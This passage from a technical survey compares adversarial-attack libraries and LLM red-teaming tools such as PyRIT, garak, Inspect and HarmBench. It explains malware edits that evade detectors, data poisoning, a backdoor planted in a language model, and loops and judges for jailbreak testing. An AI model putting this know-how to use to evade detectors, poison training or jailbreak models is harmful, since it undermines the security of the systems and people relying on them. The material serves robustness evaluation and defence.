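A batch of 128 colour images of 224 by 224 pixels holds 19.3 million numbers, or 77 megabytes at four bytes each. If the link between CPU and GPU carries 12 gigabytes per second, one copy takes about 6.4 milliseconds. Each attack step needs a copy in each direction, so copying takes about 13 seconds over 1,000 steps. For a batch of 128 CIFAR-10 images, which are 32 by 32 pixels, one copy takes 0.13 milliseconds and copying takes about a quarter of a second over 1,000 steps.

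Arithmetic on the CPU probably takes longer than the copying. The NumPy version of a PGD step shown earlier uses seven array operations: a sign, a multiplication, two additions, a subtraction and two clips. If NumPy handles a billion numbers per second in each operation, one step takes 2.8 milliseconds for the small images and 135 milliseconds for the large ones, about ten times as long as the copying.

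The importance of these times depends on how long the model itself takes. For small images, a measurement by Catal and Günther, described below, works out at about 28 milliseconds per step for 128 images on a ResNet-50 classifier. For large images, ResNet-50 needs roughly 16 billion operations per image for a forward pass and an input gradient. The GPU in that test, an Nvidia RTX 2080 Ti, can do at most about 13 trillion operations per second, so a batch of 128 large images takes at least about 160 milliseconds.

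| Cost of one step for 128 images | 32 × 32 pixels | 224 × 224 pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Copying both ways (estimate) | 0.26 ms | 13 ms |
| NumPy arithmetic (estimate) | 2.8 ms | 135 ms |
| ResNet-50, forward and backward | 28 ms | at least 160 ms |

On these assumptions, going through NumPy adds about 11% to the time for a step on small images but could nearly double it on large ones, mostly because of the arithmetic. The relative slowdown is greater with faster GPUs. If the GPU were ten times as fast, the network might need only 16 milliseconds for the large images, and the program would spend most of its time on the CPU.

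Attacking images one at a time can be much slower than attacking them in batches, because a single small image leaves most of a GPU idle. If one CIFAR-10 image took 10 milliseconds per step and a batch of 128 took 28, attacking the 128 images separately would take about 46 times as long. A NumPy library can avoid this slowdown by supporting batches, as Foolbox 2 did, while keeping its wrappers.

### Six libraries on the same type of GPU

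Catal and Günther timed six libraries, including ARES, another PyTorch library, on CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, using ResNet-50 and a single RTX 2080 Ti. The first two columns below show their results converted to seconds. The last column is the PGD time minus the FGSM time, divided by 19, the number of additional steps. This removes most of the fixed overhead, such as loading the images.

| Library | FGSM | PGD, 20 steps | Each additional step |
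|---|---|---|---|
| ARES | 27 | 183 | 8.2 |
| AdvSecureNet | 24 | 209 | 9.7 |
| Foolbox | 23 | 220 | 10.4 |
| advertorch | 11 | 218 | 10.9 |
| CleverHans | 15 | 232 | 11.4 |
| ART | 49 | 660 | 32.1 |

Foolbox, the only one of the six libraries with a translation layer, falls in the middle of the PyTorch-native attacks. Like AttackBench's runtimes, this supports the Foolbox developers' claim. The other libraries differ from one another by more than any visible slowdown from translation.

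ART took about three times as long per step as Foolbox or advertorch, but copying can't be the main reason. Copying all 50,000 images both ways takes about 0.1 seconds at the assumed speed, and the NumPy arithmetic takes about 1.1 seconds, so together they account for only about 1.2 of the 21 extra seconds. ART may not have used NumPy for the steps, since its documentation lists both PyTorch and NumPy versions of PGD, and Catal and Günther don't say which they ran.

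Batch size is another possible cause. ART's attacks can split the images they receive into smaller batches, and Catal and Günther don't report the size they used. Programming mistakes can also add time. For example, ART 1.11.1 fixed a redundant conversion to NumPy in the PyTorch wrapper's prediction method, according to release notes on Safety CLI.

Kim, in *Adversarial-Attacks-PyTorch*, published a smaller comparison on 50 CIFAR-10 images and an RTX 2080. Kim wrote Torchattacks, one of the three libraries in the test. These are the times for PGD under L∞, in milliseconds:

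| Model | Torchattacks | Foolbox | ART |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 174 | 354 | 1,384 |
| Wong2020Fast | 52 | 56 | 437 |
| Rice2020Overfitting | 1,348 | 1,856 | 4,704 |

Each model had the same accuracy under attack from all three libraries (0%, 44% and 58% for the three models), so the attacks were about equally strong. Foolbox was slower than Torchattacks by 180, 4 and 508 milliseconds, respectively. A translation layer performs the same operations whatever the model is, so the time it adds should be similar for all three models, and something else must explain most of the difference. Kim notes that Foolbox's times also include measuring the model's accuracy.

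ART took 3.5 to 8.4 times as long as Torchattacks. Copying 50 images both ways takes about 0.1 milliseconds, so copying alone would need almost 4,000 round trips to account for even the smallest gap, 385 milliseconds.

The Carlini–Wagner attack shows that such timings may have little to do with copying. On the undefended model, Torchattacks took 2.6 seconds and ART took 197. Copying would explain the gap only if ART had made about 1.9 million round trips. ART also made larger changes to the images, with an average L2 distance of 0.59 compared with 0.40. Its developers had replaced the original attack's optimizer with a line search, so the comparison is partly between two different algorithms. Smaller batches could also contribute, because if ART attacked the 50 images separately, that alone could make it nearly 50 times slower.

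### Inside a training loop and on several GPUs

Ding and colleagues expected fast attacks to matter most in adversarial training. Catal and Günther also timed adversarial training, but only for three libraries, which didn't include advertorch. One pass through CIFAR-10 took 4.9 minutes with ART, 5.1 with AdvSecureNet and 15.9 with ARES. ARES had the fastest PGD attack of the six libraries and ART the slowest, so the attack timings don't predict the training timings. On ImageNet, AdvSecureNet took 240 minutes, ART 323 and ARES 627. Catal and Günther don't give the attack settings used in training, and a different number of steps could reverse these rankings.

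AdvSecureNet's times on one or more GPUs, in minutes, were:

| Task | 1 GPU | 4 GPUs | 7 GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, CIFAR-10 | 0.40 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| PGD with 20 steps, CIFAR-10 | 3.48 | 2.47 | 1.78 |
| Adversarial training, CIFAR-10 | 5.07 | 4.03 | 2.77 |
| Adversarial training, ImageNet | 240 | 33 | 30 |

On CIFAR-10, seven GPUs did not double the speed. On ImageNet, four GPUs were more than seven times as fast as one, a larger gain than extra hardware alone would normally give. Something else, such as slow image loading or a smaller batch, probably slowed the run on one GPU.

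For ordinary attacks, users of other libraries can get a similar benefit without built-in support. A tester can start seven copies of a Foolbox script and give each one a seventh of the images. Adversarial training is harder to split by hand because the GPUs have to combine their weight gradients after every training step.

### A test that would separate the costs

A controlled test would run one PGD algorithm in five forms:

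1. Plain PyTorch.
2. The same steps through EagerPy.
3. PyTorch steps with an unnecessary copy to the CPU and back.
4. NumPy steps through a wrapper.
5. NumPy steps through a wrapper, one image at a time.

The first two forms differ only in the translation layer, the first and third only in copying, the third and fourth only in where the arithmetic runs, and the last two only in batching. All five should use the same model, starting points, number of steps and, except for the last, batch size. They should also return the same images, apart from small rounding differences. The tester could add a sixth in the style of Adversarial Library, whose developers prefer PyTorch's low-level functions for efficiency, to measure how much time hand-tuning saves.

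PyTorch queues work for the GPU and lets the Python program continue before that work is done, so reading the clock too early measures only the queuing time. The tester has to wait for the GPU to finish before each reading and discard the first few runs, which include start-up time. Repeating the test with images and networks of different sizes would show where each source of delay matters. To test Ding and colleagues' claim directly, the tester could then run each version inside the same adversarial training program.

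If Foolbox's developers are right, the first two times should be almost equal, except perhaps for networks so small that Python overhead takes up much of each step.

### When TensorFlow 1 and MXNet ended

TensorFlow 1 required users to define a computation graph before running it. TensorFlow 2, released in 2019, made eager execution the default, so operations run immediately. Wrapper-based libraries could adapt by adding a new wrapper. Foolbox 2.4.0 added support for TensorFlow 2 in both graph and eager modes, according to PyUp, while its attacks still ran in NumPy.

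CleverHans needed more work because its attacks were written as TensorFlow 1 programs. According to Safety, its developers released version 3.1.0 as the last to support TensorFlow 1 and Python 2. It already included trial versions of attacks for TensorFlow 2, PyTorch and JAX. CleverHans 4.0.0 dropped TensorFlow 1 from the main library. As part of this change, the developers emptied the folder of example programs and invited users to submit new ones.

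A translation layer can narrow the range of learning libraries that an attack library supports. The documentation of Foolbox 2 lists seven, but Foolbox 3 supports only three, because EagerPy has no translation for MXNet, Theano or Lasagne. ART kept its wrappers much longer. It supported TensorFlow 1 and MXNet, which the Apache Software Foundation retired in 2023, until Trusted-AI's *ART 1.20.0* removed both in 2025, almost six years after TensorFlow 2 appeared. An old wrapper needs few changes if the library behind it has stopped changing, but to test it, developers have to keep old versions of that library and of Python running.

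### Which libraries still have releases

By mid-2026, several of the best-known attack libraries had gone years without a release. Where a release date isn't available, the table gives the latest year of contributions that Catal and Günther recorded in June 2024.

| Library | Main learning libraries | Latest release or contribution |
|---|---|---|
| torchattack | PyTorch | 1.7.2, December 2025 |
| ART | PyTorch, TensorFlow, scikit-learn and others | 1.20.1, July 2025 |
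| Foolbox | PyTorch, TensorFlow, JAX | 3.3.4, early 2024 |
| secml | scikit-learn, PyTorch | Contributions in 2024 |
| AdvSecureNet | PyTorch | Contributions in 2024 |
| Torchattacks | PyTorch | 3.5.1, October 2023 |
| ARES | PyTorch | Contributions in 2023 |
| advertorch | PyTorch | Contributions in 2022 |
| CleverHans | PyTorch, TensorFlow, JAX | 4.0.0, 2021 |

The first entry, torchattack, is a separate project from Kim's Torchattacks, despite the almost identical name. According to PyPI, torchattack specializes in black-box attacks that transfer between models.

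Foolbox 3.3.4 was still the newest version in June 2026. The project's repository recorded an upload in December 2025, but Ecosyste.ms counted no commits, or saved code changes, in the year to June 2026, possibly because the upload went to a side branch. CleverHans also had no commits in the latest year covered by its Ecosyste.ms page, and its developers list Python 3.6, PyTorch 1.7, TensorFlow 2.4 and JAX 0.2 as the tested versions.

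People still use these libraries. In mid-2026, IBM Research's ART had about 27,700 downloads in a month and Foolbox had about 13,800, including downloads by automated systems.

Slow upkeep can leave those users exposed to known vulnerabilities. releasealert.dev lists a critical vulnerability in ART, rated 9.8 out of 10 for severity, that affects versions up to 1.20.1. The ART component that runs robustness tests on Kubeflow, a system for managing machine-learning jobs, loads model files with PyTorch's `torch.load()` but without `weights_only=True`, a setting that restricts what the function will load. Code that an attacker hides in a model file can therefore run when a tester loads it. Version 1.20.1 was still the newest release in June 2026, so users couldn't fix the problem by upgrading.

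### Breadth, the translation layer or the maintainers?

Supporting many learning libraries adds work, as the long support for TensorFlow 1 shows, but it doesn't explain why projects stop. ART supports the most learning libraries of any project in the table, yet its latest release is more recent than that of every PyTorch-only library except torchattack. Releases of advertorch and Torchattacks stopped even though both libraries only had to keep up with PyTorch.

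Foolbox's reliance on EagerPy, whose last release was in August 2021, does not seem to explain why Foolbox's own releases slowed. Foolbox had three more releases after that slowdown began, and EagerPy's inactivity didn't prevent them. Both projects also depended heavily on Jonas Rauber, who was EagerPy's lead author and made 1,024 of Foolbox's 1,437 commits. He published 11 Foolbox releases, from version 3.0.0 to 3.3.1, in about a year, the last of them by early 2021. Roland Zimmermann published the three since then. One of these, 3.3.3, fixed an attack called AdamPGD that had not been using the Adam optimizer.

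CleverHans has a similar history. Its former maintainers Ian Goodfellow and Nicolas Papernot made half of its 2,476 commits, and the CleverHans Lab at the University of Toronto later took over. In all, 130 people have contributed code, so even many occasional contributors evidently don't replace one or two people who do most of the work.

The loss of leading maintainers therefore fits the record better as an explanation than breadth or the translation layer, though nine libraries are too few to prove it. Maintainers may also have left because interest was already falling, or because they considered the work finished. Funding may help keep maintainers. PyPI's *SecML-Torch Library* lists support from three European Union projects and one Italian project for SecML-Torch, secml's successor.

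Release dates are also only a rough guide to whether a library still works. A more direct test would be to install each library with current versions of Python and the machine-learning libraries it uses, run its own tests, and count the failures. For Foolbox, sorting the failures by whether they need a repair in EagerPy or in Foolbox itself would show how much of the upkeep comes from the translation layer.

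## Malware, text and poisoned training data

Most of the libraries described so far represent an input as an array of numbers and treat every array within ε of the original, and within the valid range, as a possible input. Nicolae and colleagues state this assumption for ART, where they mostly take inputs to be images whose values all lie between a fixed minimum and maximum. An image is still an image after a pixel changes from 0.50 to 0.51, but a word in a review or an instruction in a program can't be changed by such a small step. Inputs other than images also have to follow rules that projection and clipping don't check.

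### Tables with rules between columns

Suppose a bank stores marital status in three columns, for single, married and divorced, with a 1 in the right column and 0 in the others. An FGSM step with ε = 0.3 could turn a single applicant's (1, 0, 0) into (0.7, 0.3, 0.3), which is within the budget but matches no marital status. Rounding to the nearest real status restores (1, 0, 0) and undoes the attack. Such columns can make up most of a table. *TabAttackBench* (He, Ouyang and colleagues, 2025) tests five image attacks on 11 tabular datasets, and in one dataset eight categorical features take up 99 of the 105 columns.

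Columns can also depend on one another. An interest-free loan of 12,000 over 24 months has a monthly payment of 500. If an attack lowers the payment to 450 without changing the amount or the term, the values are inconsistent and a simple check at the bank would reject the row.

He and colleagues measure how plausible the altered rows are. One measure, Mahalanobis distance, is larger for changes that go against the usual pattern in the data. Suppose income and spending each have a standard deviation of 1, and their correlation is 0.9. Raising both by 1 has the same L2 length as raising one by 1 and lowering the other by 1, about 1.41, but the Mahalanobis distance is 1.03 for the first change and 4.47 for the second.

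Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024), in *TabularBench*, build the rules into the attack instead. Users write them in a readable form, roughly like this:

```text
single + married + divorced = 1
payment * term = amount
```

The benchmark's attack combines a version of PGD with a genetic algorithm. The PGD version adds a penalty for broken rules to its loss, and the genetic algorithm scores each candidate on the model's error, the size of the change and the rules it breaks. According to *Constrained Adaptive Attack* (2024), which introduced this combination, only one earlier line of work on tabular attacks had handled relations between features.

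If an attack ignores the rules, counting its impossible rows as successes understates the model's robustness. Discarding those rows afterwards overstates it, because the attack never searched for valid ones. Among models with ordinary training, Simonetto and colleagues found no relation between robustness to attacks that ignored the rules and robustness to attacks that obeyed them.

An attack that obeys the rules can still give an inconclusive result. The attack cut one credit-scoring model's accuracy from 69.5% to 7.9%. On a malware dataset with 24,222 features, most of them involved in every rule, no model lost more than two percentage points of accuracy, even without a defence. Simonetto and colleagues conclude that the malware models are robust, but the attack may have been too weak, because rules that tie together thousands of features also make the search harder.

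### Programs that must still run

Like pixels, the bytes in a program have values from 0 to 255, but the program's values are codes. On ordinary PC processors, 116 can mean "jump if equal" and 117 "jump if not equal", so changing a byte by one can reverse a program's logic.

Demetrio and Biggio (2021), in *secml-malware*, therefore start from a set of edits that leave a program's behaviour unchanged. Their library extends secml to test detectors of Windows malware. If h(x, t) is the program x after a permitted edit with content t, the attack is:

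minimize L(h(x, t)) over t

Here L falls with the detector's confidence that the program is malicious. The search can change only t, so every candidate should be a working program. The search needs no projection, because the edit defines the allowed region.

The library has three modules. `attack` holds the searches, `models` wraps two detectors so that secml can use them, and `utils` contains the code that keeps an edited file valid. As in secml, one problem can have several solvers. The white-box attacks get their gradients from PyTorch through secml. The black-box attacks use the DEAP library's genetic algorithms, which keep the best candidates and combine them.

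Demetrio and Biggio tested four kinds of edit with both searches against MalConv, a neural network that reads a program's raw bytes. MalConv detected all the test programs before the attacks. These are its detection rates afterwards:

| Kind of edit | White-box, 50 steps | Black-box, 500 queries |
|---|---|---|
| A | 28% | 42% |
| B | 5% | 10% |
| C | 80% | 65% |
| D | 45% | 100% |

The white-box search did better on three of the four edits but worse on C. Athalye and colleagues listed this as one sign that a gradient attack is failing, so 80% probably overstates the detector's robustness to C. Demetrio and Biggio don't say how many programs they used.

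The rates also depend on the code in `utils`. A bug there could break the edited programs without changing the detection rate, so an attack could be counted as a success even though the malware no longer worked. The library was still in use in 2026, when *Phantomware* used it to generate altered malware for training detectors.

### Four parts of an attack on text

No list of word changes is guaranteed to preserve meaning. A synonym that fits one sentence may not fit the next, so an attack on text has to propose changes and then check them. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *TextAttack*, divide such attacks into four parts:

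- The goal function decides whether the attack has succeeded and scores how close it is.
- The transformation proposes changes, such as replacing a word with a synonym.
- The constraints accept or reject each proposal, for example by checking its grammar.
- The search method chooses which proposals to try.

In one of their examples, replacing "perfect" with "spotless" in "Perfect performance by the actor" turns a classifier's verdict from positive to negative. A simple search for such changes looks like this in outline:

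```python
def greedy_search(original):
    text = original
    for i in words_by_importance(original):
        options = [t for t in transformation(text, i)
                   if all(c(original, t) for c in constraints)]
        if options:
            text = max(options, key=goal.score)
        if goal.reached(text):
            return text
```

Foolbox divides the same work differently:

| Task | Original Foolbox | TextAttack |
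|---|---|---|
| Deciding whether the attack succeeded | Criterion | Goal function |
| Judging the change | Distance | Constraints |
| Proposing changes | Part of each attack | Transformation |
| Choosing among them | Part of each attack | Search method |

A distance is a single number that the attack is meant to keep small, while an attack can have several constraints, each of which the altered input either meets or fails. Foolbox needs no separate transformation because most image attacks add small numbers to the input. A text attack might replace a word with a synonym, add a typing error or delete a word, and researchers may want to try each of these changes with the same search.

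Morris and colleagues assembled 16 published attacks from shared parts, whereas CleverHans has a separate module for each attack. Turning TextFooler, an attack on text classifiers, against a translation model requires only a new goal function. A 2021 survey, *Token-Modification Adversarial Attacks for Natural Language Processing*, later extended the four parts to classify published attacks.

Supporting many learning libraries is also easier for text, because a model only has to accept a list of strings and return output that the goal function can process. Of the 16 attacks, only HotFlip uses gradients to choose replacement words. The others do no arithmetic on the model's arrays, so they need no translation layer.

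Language models split text into tokens, which can be parts of words, so an attack that swaps tokens can turn "aren't" into "aren'too". TextAttack therefore keeps the original text alongside the tokens and changes the text rather than the tokens.

### Holding the constraints equal

TextFooler had reported a higher success rate than an earlier attack based on a genetic algorithm. It used a different search method, but its constraints were also looser, so nobody could tell which had made the difference. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, used TextAttack to run both searches under the same constraints. They attacked BERT, a language model trained here to classify film reviews:

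| Search method | Success, loose constraints | Success, strict constraints |
|---|---|---|
| TextFooler's greedy search | 91.1% | 10.6% |
| Genetic algorithm | 95.0% | 12.0% |

The older search was slightly better in both cases, though it needed at least 40 times as many queries. TextFooler's apparent advantage had come from its looser constraints.

The strict constraints came from tests with people. Judges rated whether TextFooler's changes preserved the meaning, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and the average was 3.28. One change turned a "surprisingly romantic ride" into a "surprisingly sappy motorbike". Morris and colleagues raised the minimum similarity between the old and new words from 0.5 to 0.9, raised the minimum for whole sentences to 0.98, and added a grammar checker. On three sets of reviews, the average ratings rose to between 3.94 and 4.18. Across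 five datasets, TextFooler's success rate fell from 85–95% to 5–15%.

For text, these thresholds serve the same purpose as ε, but their values can't be interpreted on their own. A model computes the similarity scores, and only human judges can tell whether a threshold of 0.9 is strict enough. A fixed ε can also mislead, but testers agree on what it measures.

*Searching for a Search Method* (Yoo, Morris and colleagues, 2020) extended the comparison to more search methods and three sources of replacement words. A text of 20 words with eight possible replacements each has 9²⁰ − 1 altered versions, about 12 billion billion, which is too many to try. Word ranking deletes each word in turn to measure its importance, then replaces words in order of importance, which takes at most 20 + 160 = 180 queries. Beam search tries replacements at every position and keeps the best few texts after each round.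 Particle swarm optimization gradually moves a group of 60 texts toward the best ones found.

These are the success rates on reviews from the website Yelp, again with BERT as the target. The average number of queries per successful attack is in brackets:

| Search method | Similar words by embedding | HowNet | WordNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word ranking by deletion | 33.7% (189) | 91.9% (364) | 54.3% (238) |
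| Beam search, keeping eight | 42.7% (5,546) | 95.6% (19,810) | 67.3% (9,674) |
| Particle swarm | 47.2% (20,279) | 96.6% (62,346) | 74.9% (28,971) |

An embedding represents each word as a list of numbers, while HowNet and WordNet are databases of word meanings. Taking words from HowNet instead of the embedding raised each search method's success rate by 49 to 58 percentage points. Changing the search method within one column changed the rate by 5 to 21 points. The columns also differ in their similarity checks, so the source of words may not explain the whole effect. Still, when a paper introduces a new search along with new constraints, a gain from the constraints could easily be mistaken for a gain from the search.

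Attacks rebuilt from shared components may not match the originals' results either. The genetic attack's inventors reported 97% success on one set of film reviews, while TextAttack's version reached 73%. Morris and colleagues had expected a lower figure because their version follows a faster variant with stricter language checks.

### Poisoning and the training procedure

The attacks above need only a finished model, but poisoning works through training.

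Suppose a detector gives each file one number and sets its threshold halfway between the averages of the two classes. The harmless training files have the values 1, 2 and 3, and the malicious ones 7, 8 and 9. The averages are 2 and 8, so the threshold is 5. An attacker adds a training file with the value 10 and the label "harmless". The harmless average rises to 4 and the threshold to 6, so the detector now classifies a malicious file with the value 5.5 as harmless.

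In general, the attacker chooses a training example p to solve one optimization problem inside another:

maximize L(θ*(p)) over p, where θ*(p) minimizes the training loss on the clean data and p

L measures the trained model's errors on other data. To improve p by gradient steps, the attacker has to know how the trained weights respond to it:

dθ*/dp = −H⁻¹ · ∂²L_train/∂θ∂p

H holds the second derivatives of the training loss with respect to the weights. In the example, the harmless average m minimizes ½Σ(m − xᵢ)² over four files. H is 4 and the mixed derivative is −1, so m moves by a quarter of any change in p, and the threshold moves by an eighth. Raising p from 2 (where it has no effect) to 10 therefore moves the threshold by 1.

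ART's `predict` and `loss_gradient` supply neither of these second derivatives, because both methods work on a model whose weights are already fixed. A tester can use ART's `fit` method to train a model on a poisoned dataset and measure the damage, but searching for the best poison this way is slow because it requires retraining the model for every candidate.

secml has the missing pieces for some models. Pintor and colleagues derived the gradients for poisoning by hand, as they did for evasion, and the library can poison support vector machines and several other scikit-learn classifiers. ART began with the defender's side. Version 1.0.0 had no poisoning attacks, only a filter that groups training examples by a network's inner outputs to find suspicious ones. Waheed, Duddu and Szyller (2025), in *AMULET*, now count ART among the libraries that test models against both evasion and poisoning.

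A simple backdoor attack needs no gradients. It adds a fixed trigger to some training examples and changes their labels, so its natural interface takes a dataset and returns a modified one. AMULET, a PyTorch library that covers security, privacy and fairness, departs from its uniform design for poisoning attacks, which take a dataset, while its other attacks take a model and some settings.

Even that covers only some backdoors. *SoK* (2025), a review of how researchers evaluate backdoor defences, notes that attackers can also manipulate the training process or edit the model's parameters directly. In federated learning, for example, many participants train a shared model on their own data and send in updates, so an attacker who controls some participants can manipulate training by sending malicious updates. *BackFed* (2025), a set of benchmarks for this setting, found that leading defences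 can fail under realistic patterns of participation. A test therefore has to specify who takes part in each round of training, as well as the data and the model. *BackDFL* (2026) has separate modules for datasets, models, attacks, defences and the course of the experiment.

### Adding and removing links in a graph

Li and colleagues put DeepRobust's graph attacks in a separate package from its image attacks. The graph package has its own base classes, defences and datasets. A graph consists of nodes, such as people or scientific papers, and the links between them. Its adjacency matrix has a 1 for each pair of linked nodes and a 0 for every other pair.

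One of these attacks, FGA, adapts FGSM to graphs. It computes the gradient of the loss for every entry in the matrix and makes the single change with the largest gradient. Because an entry must change from 0 to 1 in one step, the gradient can be a poor estimate of the change in loss. If the loss contains the term a², where a is the entry for a missing link, the gradient at 0 is zero, although adding the link raises the loss by 1. DeepRobust's IG-Attack instead averages the gradient along the path from 0 to 1, which gives the correct value of 1 in this example.

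Graphs also have their own criteria for a valid change. Nettack considers only changes that preserve how many links nodes typically have and which features typically occur together.

Metattack poisons the graph before training. It treats the adjacency matrix as a hyperparameter and differentiates the final loss with respect to it, so it needs the labels and the list of training nodes as well as the graph. Computing this gradient requires a record of the training operations, which a wrapper that returns NumPy arrays would break. Metattack is therefore a strong case for writing attacks directly in PyTorch.

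### One broad library or several specialised ones

A broad library lets researchers run tests that cross the usual boundaries. Waheed and colleagues planted a backdoor in a language model with three billion parameters by poisoning some of its 67,349 training sentences. They then trained it again with DP-SGD, a privacy method that limits how much any one example can influence the model. Neither the backdoor nor text had been part of DP-SGD's original purpose in the library. With the stricter of two privacy settings, the results were:

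| Poisoned sentences | Attack success, ordinary training | Attack success, DP-SGD |
|---|---|---|
| 67 | 98.9% | 2.0% |
| 673 | 99.95% | 50.2% |
| 3,367 | 100% | 98.6% |

DP-SGD would have seemed an excellent defence in a test with only 67 poisoned sentences and useless in a test with only 3,367. To run the experiment, Waheed and colleagues added three kinds of module for text without changing any existing attacks, defences or measurements. If they had used two specialised libraries, they would first have had to make the models and datasets compatible.

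AMULET trades depth for its broad coverage of risks. It has only one evasion attack, PGD. Its backdoor attacks are BadNets, which dates from 2017, and a version for text. Both change the labels of the poisoned examples, and *SoK* criticizes researchers for testing most backdoor defences only against older attacks of this kind. AMULET also supports only PyTorch.

Specialised tools can be hard to run together. In *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type*, Košťál and Jureček (2026) used five programs that generate altered malware, one of them from secml-malware. The programs relied on different and often outdated versions of Python and other software, so the researchers built a separate Docker image, a packaged software environment, for each. They also had to fix bugs in some of the programs.

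secml-malware suggests a middle way, in which a general library supplies the model wrappers and gradients, and a specialised one adds the permitted edits and validity checks. To find out how well the two parts separate, a developer could move secml-malware from secml to its successor, SecML-Torch, without touching the edits or the checks. If only the wrappers and the calls to the solver had to change, and the detection rates stayed the same, most of the specialised code would not depend on the library beneath it.

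## Testing language models through prompts and replies

Most of the strongest language models are available only through web services, where a tester sends text and gets text back, usually without access to the weights or gradients. ART's black-box wrapper covers models without this access, but it is designed for models that return labels. A language model returns text, so another program or model, called a judge, has to decide whether the attack succeeded. An attack can also last many turns, with each prompt depending on the previous reply.

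In *garak*, Derczynski, Galinkin and colleagues (2024) noted that testers of image systems could use libraries such as ART, while testers of language models depended on researchers to publish code for each attack. In 2021, Microsoft released Counterfit, a tool for attacking conventional models. According to Microsoft (2024), Counterfit didn't meet its needs for generative AI because the underlying principles and the possible attacks had changed. Microsoft's red team, which attacks the company's own systems to find weaknesses, built a new toolkit called PyRIT.

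### How four tools divide the work

Tools for testing language models mostly run some version of this loop:

```python
def run(attack, converters, target, judge, record):
    prompt = attack.first_prompt()
    while prompt is not None:
        text = prompt
        for convert in converters:
            text = convert(text)
        reply = target.send(text)
        success = judge(attack.goal, reply)
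        record.add(prompt, text, reply, success)
        prompt = attack.next_prompt(reply, success)
```

The attack chooses the prompts, and the converters change their form, for example by translating them into another language. The target passes the text to the model. Like most of TextAttack's attacks, this loop needs no translation layer.

Four tools split this work differently. PyRIT is Microsoft's toolkit, and garak is a vulnerability scanner whose code NVIDIA hosts. Inspect is a general testing framework from the UK AI Security Institute and Meridian Labs. HarmBench is a 2024 benchmark for attacks on language models and defences against them.

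| Task | PyRIT | garak | Inspect | HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching the model | Target | Generator | Model provider | Target model |
| Supplying harmful requests | Dataset | Probe | Dataset | List of behaviours |
| Choosing the prompts | Attack | Probe | Solver | Attack method |
| Changing their form | Converter | Buff | Solver | Part of each attack |
| Judging replies | Scorer | Detector | Scorer | Classifier |
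| Keeping records | Database | Report file and list of hits | Log file | Test cases and replies |

PyRIT has the most separate parts. Microsoft compares them to Lego bricks and wants users to be able to swap any of them. A target can be something other than a model, such as a storage account that holds a document for a model to read later.

In garak, a probe contains the requests and the method of attack, and detectors check for the failure that the probe is meant to cause. One probe tests whether a model recommends software packages that don't exist. Its detector looks up each name in a package index such as PyPI, which is more reliable than asking another language model.

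According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Inspect* documentation, a test consists of a dataset, a solver and a scorer. The solver can be a single call to the model or an agent that uses tools over many turns. Inspect has no separate component for attacks, but a developer can write an attack as a solver and use the same logs and scorers as for a mathematics test.

HarmBench divides the work into three steps: generating the test cases, collecting the model's replies and judging them. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, define the attack success rate for a harmful behaviour y as:

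ASR = (1/N) · Σ c(f_T(xᵢ), y)

Here x₁, …, x_N are the test cases, f_T(xᵢ) is the model's reply to xᵢ, cut off after T tokens, and c is the judge, which returns 1 for success and 0 for failure. Changing T, c, or the software inside f that turns a message into tokens can change the rate even if the attack and the model's weights stay the same.

### Web services and local weights

The package page for version 1.2.1 of Microsoft's *PyRIT* lists connections to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and many other services. PyRIT can also test a complete application through web requests or an automated browser. Most of its targets call a service, but Microsoft also documents `HuggingFaceChatTarget`, which loads a model's weights and runs the model on the tester's machine.

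garak and Inspect can do both too. garak connects to hosted services, models from Hugging Face, local model files and any Python function that returns text. The UK AI Security Institute's *Model Providers* page lists hosted services alongside programs for running models locally, such as vLLM and Ollama. HarmBench's first experiments covered 33 models and defences, some with public weights and some without.

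A library can load a model's weights without giving attacks access to its gradients. PyRIT's local target, for example, still takes a prompt and returns a reply. An attack such as GCG, which uses gradients to choose which tokens to replace, needs the model itself. *AdversariaLLM* (Beyer et al., 2025) describes a toolbox of the same name that passes each attack the model and its tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. As a result, the toolbox currently concentrates on models with public weights. PyRIT and AdversariaLLM differ in much the same way as ART, which wraps models, and advertorch, which uses PyTorch directly.

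Targets also differ in what a tester can do to a conversation. Some multi-turn attacks replace an earlier message, which works only if the tester controls the conversation's history. A chat interface that accepts a full list of messages allows this, but many finished applications keep the history on their own servers, where the tester can't edit it. In PyRIT, each target declares its capabilities. If an attack needs an editable history and the target lacks one, PyRIT raises an error, much as ART does when a user tries to run PGD on a random forest.

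If a target lacks certain other capabilities, PyRIT can adapt the conversation. For example, it might merge separate instructions into the user's message. The attack can then run, but the model receives a different input from the one PyRIT would send to a target with those capabilities. A comparison between two targets needs to record whether PyRIT made such a change.

### Two judges and 100 replies

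PyRIT's first judges searched replies for particular words. *Scoring Scorers* (Song, 2026) gives the example of treating "Sorry" as a sign that the model had refused. The language models that the team later used as judges made different mistakes. They sometimes flagged off-topic or harmless replies that sounded dangerous, and missed harmful content surrounded by disclaimers and polite language.

Suppose an attack produces 100 replies, and people who read them all find 30 harmful. A keyword judge counts every reply without a refusal phrase as a success. A model judge classifies each reply by whether it does what the attacker asked.

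| Kind of reply | Number | Keyword judge: successes | Model judge: successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| Begins with a refusal, then complies | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| Complies | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| Complies, with many disclaimers | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Goes off topic | 20 | 20 | 2 |
| Total | 100 | 42 | 26 |

For the same replies, the attack success rate is 42% with one judge and 26% with the other. The judges disagree about 32 replies, twice as many as the 16-point gap suggests, since disagreements in opposite directions cancel out in the totals. If one paper reported 42% for a new attack and another reported 26% for an older one, the judges alone could explain the difference.

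The human labels show that the model judge is better. Only 22 of the keyword judge's 42 successes are real, a precision of 52%, compared with 24 of 26, or 92%, for the model judge. The model judge's overall success rate is four points too low here, but the error would be much larger for a model that surrounds most of its harmful answers with disclaimers, because the judge would miss far more of them.

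Testers can run several judges on stored replies without generating the replies again. Inspect can do this from a log, as the UK AI Security Institute's *Scoring Workflow* page explains, and by default it adds the new scores next to the old ones. Testers should also choose the judge explicitly, because in one of Inspect's built-in scorers the model being tested grades its own replies unless the user names another model.

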